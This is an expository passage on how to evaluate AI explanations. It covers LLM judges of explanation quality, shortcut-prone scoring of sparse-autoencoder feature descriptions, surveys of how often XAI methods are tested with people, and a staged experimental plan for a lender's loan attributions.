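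Kazmierczak and colleagues also tried using the score to produce explanations. They started with RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture and favours the masks that keep the classifier confident. They then rated each mask by

λ × predicted human rating + (1 − λ) × classifier's confidence

A moderate λ gave slightly neater heatmaps. With λ = 1, which ignores the classifier, the heatmaps highlighted invented regions and omitted real ones. This is expected from the formula, but it shows how an explanation can suit a judge of human taste while no longer describing the model.

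Choosing the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each picture did less harm to faithfulness, which averaged 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods. Both figures are correlations close to zero, so faithfulness was low to begin with.

### Describing a feature and predicting where it is active

In automated interpretability, language models both write the explanations and test them. Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, too many for people to examine. One language model, the explainer, reads passages in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common, for example "words beginning with *sta*". Another, the scorer, reads only the description and predicts where the feature is active in other passages. If the description is right, the scorer should predict activity on "station" and "static" but not on "river".

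Researchers score these predictions in several ways. In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In fuzzing, the scorer is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description. The score is balanced accuracy, on which guessing gives 0.5. It is the average of the share of active passages the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects.

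This method looks more objective than a rating because the model's activations supply the right answer. But a high score supports a description only if the scorer couldn't have got it without the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2, a small language model. The runs came from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features.

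Each active passage was a 17-token excerpt centered on the feature's peak, so the ninth token nearly always had a mark. In inactive passages it hardly ever did. Chen tested a rule that ignores the description and the words and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. If that token has a mark in 96% of active passages and in no inactive ones, the rule scores (0.96 + 1.00) ÷ 2 = 0.98. On the actual runs it scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers.

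The score of 0.979 depends on reconstructed data. Neuronpedia had stored the passages and the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the site's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. If the marks on inactive passages were at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. Another rule avoids this problem by using only the number of marks, which averaged 3.6 on inactive passages and 1.9 on active ones. It scored 0.969.

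Chen didn't find that the scorers cheated. In the few active passages where the ninth token had no mark, each of three language models still answered "yes" at least 9 times out of 11, which the ninth-token rule would not do. Whether the models used the number of marks is unsettled. A program can score above 0.838 without a description, so that score alone is not evidence of a good description.

For a cleaner test, Chen cut 64-token passages at random positions, so that the peak could fall anywhere. The test used simulation, which needs no marks, and the scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set options instead of writing text. Across 49 features, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it read the right description and 0.013 when it read another feature's. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Jev must therefore have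 used the descriptions, although 0.331 is a modest correlation. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the wrong ones.

Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's excerpts for 44 of the 49 features. But its scores ranked the features similarly on both sets of passages (ρ = .732), so earlier conclusions about which features have better descriptions may still hold. Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the best score that a rule can get without the explanation.

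### Failures that the scores miss

Even a good test of a feature's description can miss a fault in the feature itself. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 16,384 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Three language models described each feature, and each description received three automatic scores. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the three models and also the scorer.

The researchers distinguished faults in a feature from faults in its description. A description may miss a pattern in spelling or context. A feature may be noisy, meaning it is active on passages with nothing in common, or two features may split one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both descriptions were accurate, and an expert could see the arbitrary split only by comparing the two features.

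Three interpretability experts each spent about two hours sorting features using a visual tool. They gave between 85 and 106 features a final category by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a procedure that sorted features by applying fixed thresholds, mostly to the automatic scores. On a reference set of 233 features, this procedure identified 10% of the noisy features and labelled 58% of them as "well explained". The experts, with the classifier, identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features.

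The automatic procedure did better than the experts on some measures. It found 84% of the features that really were well explained, compared with 55% to 75% for the experts, and 77% of the arbitrary splits, compared with 23% to 44%. The experts' scores were lower partly because the classifier extended their judgements badly.

The reference labels are also open to question because one of the researchers assigned them after consulting the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, so the standard for judging the automatic procedure depended partly on a language model. The 233 features were ones that the experts had labelled, and the tool had steered the experts towards difficult cases, so the 58% is not an estimate for all 16,384 features. It is still a reason for caution about using high-scoring features in a safety audit, since a noisy feature with a confidently worded description could send the auditors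 looking in the wrong place.

### Cheap repetition and the risk of tuning

Using a language model instead of human judges saves money. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues paid each participant £6.50, or £312 in all, to rate six explanations. Their language model judge completed 17,252 questionnaires, a scale that makes it practical to test every combination of method, model and audience. Anyone with the prompt can also repeat the procedure, whereas a new group of participants may differ from the last.

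However, when Chen gave Jev the same inputs again, fewer than 10% of its values matched exactly, although the two sets had a correlation above .99. Averaging repeated ratings also reduces only random error. If a judge overrates confident prose, the average of 10,000 ratings will overrate it too.

This matters more once developers use the judge's ratings to improve explanations. Suppose a rating is the sum of an explanation's usefulness and an unrelated error, and the two vary equally. If the lender generates 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest rating, about half of the apparent gain will be error. Training a model to write for the judge could be worse, because exploiting the judge's errors, such as overrating confident prose, may be easier than making explanations more useful.

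Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest generating further explanations wherever the judge's ratings are too low, which would create pressure to produce explanations that the judge rates highly. Optimizing explanations for a score can make them inaccurate. Heatmaps tuned only for predicted ratings highlighted regions that the classifier had not used, and some natural language autoencoders converged on false wording that helped only their own reconstructor.

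Scorers can go wrong in training too. Chen trained a small model to predict activity from Neuronpedia's excerpts and their descriptions, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% of that. The model trained with descriptions did use them, since it kept only 31% of its score when given descriptions of other features. But its score fell to 0.193 on passages cut at random positions, so its score on Neuronpedia's excerpts was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

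### What a substitute would have to pass

Evidence that a language model can replace human judges for one purpose may not apply to another. If the lender wants to know whether applicants will find a refusal letter confusing, applicants' ratings are the right standard, and a model that predicts those ratings within each criterion might be good enough. If the lender wants its officers to catch more of the AI's errors, it has to compare the model's judgments with the number of errors officers catch.

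Suppose the officers have already worked with ten pairs of explanation formats, and the lender knows which format in each pair helped them catch more errors. The substitute should predict the better format in each pair without having seen the results. Guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time, so nine correct predictions would be good evidence that the substitute's predictions are based on something relevant.

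The substitute might only have learned that officers do better with shorter explanations. The lender should therefore check how well a rule based only on length and layout predicts the same results. It should also swap in explanations from other applicants' cases. If the substitute's predictions hardly change, it isn't using the content. As when testing people's ratings, the lender should include some fluent but false explanations, to see whether the substitute predicts their effect on officers.

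A language model judge that passes these tests could replace the officers in choosing between ordinary explanation formats for similar loans. Before using it to write or select explanations in bulk, the lender should tune some explanations to score highly with the judge and give them to officers. If the officers catch no more errors than before, the judge's scores are no longer a reliable guide once explanations are tuned to them. The lender would also need to repeat a smaller version of the comparison whenever the judge, the lending model or the type of explanation changes, so it would still need some of its officers' time.

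## How to test a claim about an explanation

Suppose a software company offers to attach attributions to every score the lender produces, and advertises this as "explainable lending". The phrase is too vague to test, because the company could mean at least four things by it: that the attributions are true of the model, that the people who receive them understand the model, that officers make better decisions with them, or that refused applicants can act on them or object. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that the type of evaluation should match the claim. Freiesleben and König (2023) repeat the principle in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* because researchers still propose many methods without stating a purpose.

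| Claim | Test | Participants | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attributions are true of the model | Compare them with the model's behaviour | None | They credit a feature that the model doesn't use |
| Recipients understand the model | Ask them to predict its output for new cases | The people who will receive the attributions | They predict no better than people without attributions |
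| Officers decide better | Have them decide past cases, including some the model got wrong | Loan officers | They catch no more of the model's errors than officers without attributions |
| Refused applicants can act or object | Record what they do after a refusal | Refused applicants, or people playing the part | Their next steps work no more often than those of people without attributions |

Testing the first claim requires no human participants. Freiesleben and König list the belief that every XAI paper needs human studies as one of the field's misconceptions, and they are clearly right in the case of this claim. An analyst can check −4 and −12 against the formula, and automatic faithfulness tests provide a rougher check of the same kind for a neural network.

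To test the second claim, the lender could ask our applicant whether one fewer late payment would have secured the loan (yes, the score would have been 4) and whether an income of 44 would have done so (no, the score would have been −0.4). An applicant who has the two attributions but not the cut-off must guess. Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend also asking people how well they think they understand (*Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany). Comparing this self-assessment with their answers to the test questions shows whether they are overconfident.

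Whether people understand an explanation and whether it improves their decisions need separate tests. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people online to decide eight loan applications. One group worked alone, one had an AI's advice, and four had the advice with different kinds of explanation. People found counterfactuals less understandable, but counterfactuals improved their accuracy, while SHAP attributions did not. A lender that chose an explanation only by how easy it was to understand might therefore have rejected counterfactuals.

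People also need different explanations for acting on a decision and for contesting it. Freiesleben and König point out that a counterfactual meant to help someone get a loan should leave out age, because nobody can lower their age. But a counterfactual meant to help someone contest the decision may need to include it, because age discrimination is a good reason to object.

### Twelve properties and the claims they support

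Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, divide the quality of explanations into twelve properties:

- **Content:** correctness (faithfulness), completeness (how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers), consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar ones), contrastivity (the explanation distinguishes this outcome from others) and covariate complexity (how hard the features are to understand).
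- **Presentation:** compactness (size), composition (format and organisation) and confidence (whether the explanation includes accurate probabilities).
- **User:** context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what people already believe, or plausibility) and controllability (whether the user can influence the explanation).

They found automatic tests for all twelve, but some of these are poor substitutes for tests with people. For instance, a program can estimate how hard it would be to act on a counterfactual, but how hard it is to earn another 5,000 depends on the applicant's job.

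Nauta and colleagues recommend measuring as many of the properties as possible. Most of the papers that measured any properties covered only one or two, and those that measured one often chose coherence. Coherence is plausibility, so a high coherence score supports none of the four claims.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced XAI methods at 12 leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved experts in the relevant field (about 5% of all the papers). A third of the papers offered only examples as evidence.

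Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a far lower figure, 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two teams counted. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of each paper. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research papers, first for terms such as "explainable AI" and then for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read the 253 papers that passed the second search and found that 128 had a human test, 109 did not and 16 were off topic.

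Nobody checked the other 18,001 papers, so a paper that described its experiment only in the main text counted as having none. The search terms also left out "user study", a very common name for such an experiment. The collections also differ. Suh and colleagues included any paper with the right words in its title or abstract, whereas Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method at a selective conference.

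The 0.7% is therefore a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. But a share of 22% would mean that about 4,000 papers in their collection had user studies, 31 times as many as they found. That share is probably too high for such a broad collection, but their search can't rule it out.

A newer count falls between the two. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 XAI papers from three leading machine learning conferences. The model found user studies in 11% of the papers and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56%. Its answers matched a human check in 88% of 25 cases. None of these figures covers research on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Mangold and colleagues cite a review of 62 studies in which 59% included a user evaluation. Between 10%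 and 20% seems a fair estimate of the share of new methods at machine learning conferences that are tested in user studies.

Many of these tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers with human tests, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Suh and colleagues found that many used students instead of the pilots or doctors the method was meant for, and a number used only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, and participants could answer yes even if all four claims were false. Others compared the method with an obviously bad alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

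### What to compare the attributions with

The lender needs three experiments, one each for its developers, its officers and its refused applicants. In each experiment, some people get the attributions, some get no explanation and some get a meaningless one.

The third group is necessary because people may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people chess tactics with an AI assistant. Some learners got useful explanations of the recommended moves, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Others got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing because they already knew that the assistant recommended the best move. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that learners found both kinds equally satisfying.

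Lukassen and colleagues used LLM judges to run a similar check on texts that a language model had written from SHAP scores for electricity-use forecasts. The texts didn't improve the judges' accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the judges' confidence. A control showed that this increase came from having a text at all rather than from its content. Because the judges were LLMs, the result is only weak evidence about people.

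Few researchers include a control group that gets a meaningless explanation, as *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes. None of the experiments sketched in the Dagstuhl report has one. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends adding a group that gets, for example, random explanations when comparing methods. It also recommends running a pilot and publicly registering the plan, so that researchers can't choose a favorable measure afterwards.

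The lender's meaningless explanation could be "The score reflects this applicant's income and payment record". This is true of every applicant, so it can't mislead anyone, but it says nothing specific about this one. A false explanation would be a worse control, because the attributions might do better than it just by not misleading people, even if they didn't help them.

### A plan for the developer, the officer and the applicant

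An analyst first checks that the attributions are true of the model. The lender then registers the following plan.

| | Developers | Loan officers | Refused applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Look for faults in nine models | Decide 40 past applications with the AI's advice | Choose a next step after a refusal |
| Cases where the model is wrong | Six models have a planted fault | The advice is wrong in 8 cases | In half of the refusals, one late payment is a stranger's |
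| Main measure | Share of faults identified | Share of wrong advice rejected | Share who choose the cheapest step that would secure the loan |
| Number of people | 12 | 126 | 363 |

**Developers.** Stumpf and colleagues warn that if a model improves after developers see explanations, this doesn't show that the explanations helped, because the developers might have improved it anyway. Each developer therefore works on two faulty models with attributions, two with the meaningless sentence and two with neither, in random order. Each developer also gets one sound model per condition, so that the lender can identify those who report faults in every model. The lender can also retrain each model as the developer suggests and measure whether it improves.

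Twelve developers together make 24 attempts to find faults in faulty models in each condition. If the attempts are roughly independent, the experiment would probably detect a rise from 25% to 65% in the share of faults found, but would usually miss a rise from 25% to 40%. A small team can therefore learn only whether attributions help its developers a lot.

**Loan officers.** Cau and Spano wanted to see whether people relied on the AI too much, so they made it wrong in three of eight cases, although its accuracy on test data was about 83%. Frequent errors give more information per participant but may make people unusually suspicious. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that a hospital triage experiment use an AI that is right 80% of the time and report results separately for right and wrong advice. In a test with 40 loan applications, the AI would match that rate by being wrong on eight.

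The lender also has to know which advice was wrong. Stumpf and colleagues point out that nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender can run the current model on old applications that it approved, but these applicants were probably safer than average. Four of the eight errors could instead come from mistakes planted in the credit record, because the right decision would then be known. An attribution of −12 for late payments might prompt an officer to check whose payments they were.

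In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants decided each loan application alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision. This shows when the advice changes someone's mind. But making people commit to an answer first can itself improve their decisions, so the lender should use this procedure only if its officers will also decide before seeing the advice.

The share of wrong advice rejected can't be the only measure, since an officer who rejected everything would score 100%. The plan should also require that the total cost of the officers' mistakes doesn't rise.

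In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants played someone whom a bank's algorithm had refused a €1,500 loan. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), they played small-business owners who could apply repeatedly, pay to improve their qualifications with no guarantee of success, or stop applying. The lender could combine the two designs by having participants play our applicant, receive a refusal and the applicant's payment history, and spend part of their participation fee on a next step.

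If all three late payments are genuine, the cheapest way to get the loan is to raise income by 5 thousand, and disputing the record wastes money. If one payment belongs to someone else, disputing it secures the loan and costs much less than raising income. Attributions that led everyone to dispute their records would therefore help in only half of the cases. With 121 people in each group, the lender would have about a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who choose correctly.

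Having people play the applicants also avoids a legal problem. The GDPR entitles people like the Austrian phone customer to a meaningful explanation, so the lender shouldn't give real applicants a meaningless one for an experiment. It could later compare two complete letters with real applicants by counting successful corrections and new applications.

### Why 126 officers

Cau and Spano calculated before recruiting that they needed 286 people, based on a conventional "medium" effect. It would be better to start from the smallest gain that would justify buying the tool. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

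n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × s² ÷ d²

where d is the smallest gain worth detecting and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a gain of size d. The usual standard is 80%, but the attributions have to beat two groups, and with 90% for each comparison the chance of detecting both gains is at least 80%.

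The lender can take a first estimate of s from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study of loan decisions. Participants without explanations followed 70.7% of the AI's recommendations on average, with a standard deviation of 28.4 percentage points. If s is 28, the lender needs 42 officers per group (126 in all) to detect a gain of 20 points, and 165 per group (495 in all) to detect a gain of 10 points. Officers may vary more than this in how they treat wrong advice, so the lender should estimate s again in its own pilot.

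The plan should also specify what result would refute the claim, because failing to find a gain doesn't prove that there isn't one. With 42 officers per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either side of the observed gain. If the officers with attributions reject wrong advice 5 points more often, the interval runs from −7 to 17, which excludes the 20-point gain the lender wanted and refutes the claim. A gain of 15 points would show that the attributions help. A gain of 10 would leave the question open, since the interval would include both 0 and 20.

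Few lenders can spare 126 officers. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), a study of tools for investigating fairness, recruited six. A smaller lender could have each officer work under all three conditions, using different applications for each. If an officer's results under any two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 21 officers would be enough to detect a 20-point difference. But officers who learn from the attributions how much late payments count can still use this knowledge after the attributions are gone, which would hide some of the benefit. The lender should therefore vary the order of the conditions and check whether the results from each officer's first condition show an effect in the same direction.

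### Whether an explanation leads to action

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that developers often generate explanations and then discard them without doing anything differently. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used XAI methods. About three quarters found them at least moderately helpful, but 38% had trouble fitting them into their work and 44% didn't know how to check their quality. People who like XAI may have been more willing to answer, so these difficulties are probably at least this common.

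One proposed remedy is to specify what the recipient of an explanation can change and who is allowed to change it. An officer who notices a stranger's late payment in an applicant's record but has no authority to correct it can't help the applicant, however good the attributions are. The experiment with the officers would not reveal this problem if it let them correct records that they can't correct at work.

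Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, suggest that developers name the action they expect each piece of information to prompt, then test whether users take it. To help, they interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems and compiled a catalogue of 12 kinds of information and 60 actions. The actions include asking the system for more information, consulting a colleague and changing one's expectations.

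The catalogue is a good source of hypotheses, but it records only what people said they would do with a mock-up. Mansi and colleagues also count changes of mind as actions, and these were more than four fifths of the actions they recorded. One doctor, for example, trusted a model more after learning which variables it used. Such changes matter, but if trusting the model counts as acting on an explanation, the clerk's false story about the change of jobs could pass the test. The lender should therefore count only steps that it can observe and compare with the right answer, such as disputing the wrong payment.

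The doctors and teachers would also have used the AI systems themselves. Patients, pupils and refused applicants may want to do quite different things, so the lender would need to interview some applicants before deciding which steps to offer in its experiment.

### Cheap tests first

One objection is that nobody has the resources to do all this for every method. Nauta and colleagues report two more arguments against testing everything with people. Small changes in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could test, and an early user study can lead researchers to abandon a good idea before it is ready.

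These are good reasons to run the cheap tests first, so that only a few explanations reach the expensive ones. Stumpf and colleagues likewise recommend checking that explanations are technically sound before showing them to users.

| Stage | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and the result that would refute it | Claims too vague to test, such as "helps trust" |
| 2. Compare the explanations with the model | Explanations that are false, or that change greatly between similar cases |
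| 3. Try them on simulated users | Explanations that lack information the task requires |
| 4. Watch five to ten people use them | Confusing wording, and tasks that are too easy or too hard |
| 5. Run a randomised experiment with volunteers | Explanations that do no better than a meaningless sentence on a simplified task |
| 6. Repeat it with the intended recipients on realistic cases | The claim that the explanations improve these people's decisions or actions |
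| 7. Keep measuring after deployment | The claim that the benefit lasts |

The first stage takes almost no effort. Moshkovitz and colleagues include it in a checklist for XAI papers, which asks whether any experiment could refute the main claim. The second and third stages might take an analyst a few days. The third would show that nobody can work out the lender's decisions from −4 and −12 without the cut-off, and having the officers discover this would waste their time.

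The fifth stage costs less than the objection suggests. Participants in the pilot study of loan decisions earned $1.50 for about ten minutes. At that rate, 495 volunteers could spend 40 minutes each on the officers' task for about $3,000, and doubling their pay would keep the cost under $6,000. The sixth stage would take 126 officers away from their work for 84 hours in total. If the lender began with 20 versions of its explanation and the earlier stages eliminated 18, it would have to run the sixth stage for only the remaining two.

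An explanation that passes one stage may fail the next, and the early stages can also reject explanations that would have worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be faithful if a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output, so the second stage could eliminate an explanation that helps officers catch errors. The lender should accept that loss because it also owes applicants a true account of the decision. Volunteers may fail to benefit from an explanation that experienced officers could use, so the lender should let borderline versions through to the sixth stage.

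A company that can't afford the later stages can still make a smaller claim. After the second stage, it can advertise that its attributions agree with the model on the tests it names. After the fifth, it can add that the attributions helped volunteers catch errors in simplified loan decisions. It can't promise the lender better decisions until loan officers have taken part in the tests.
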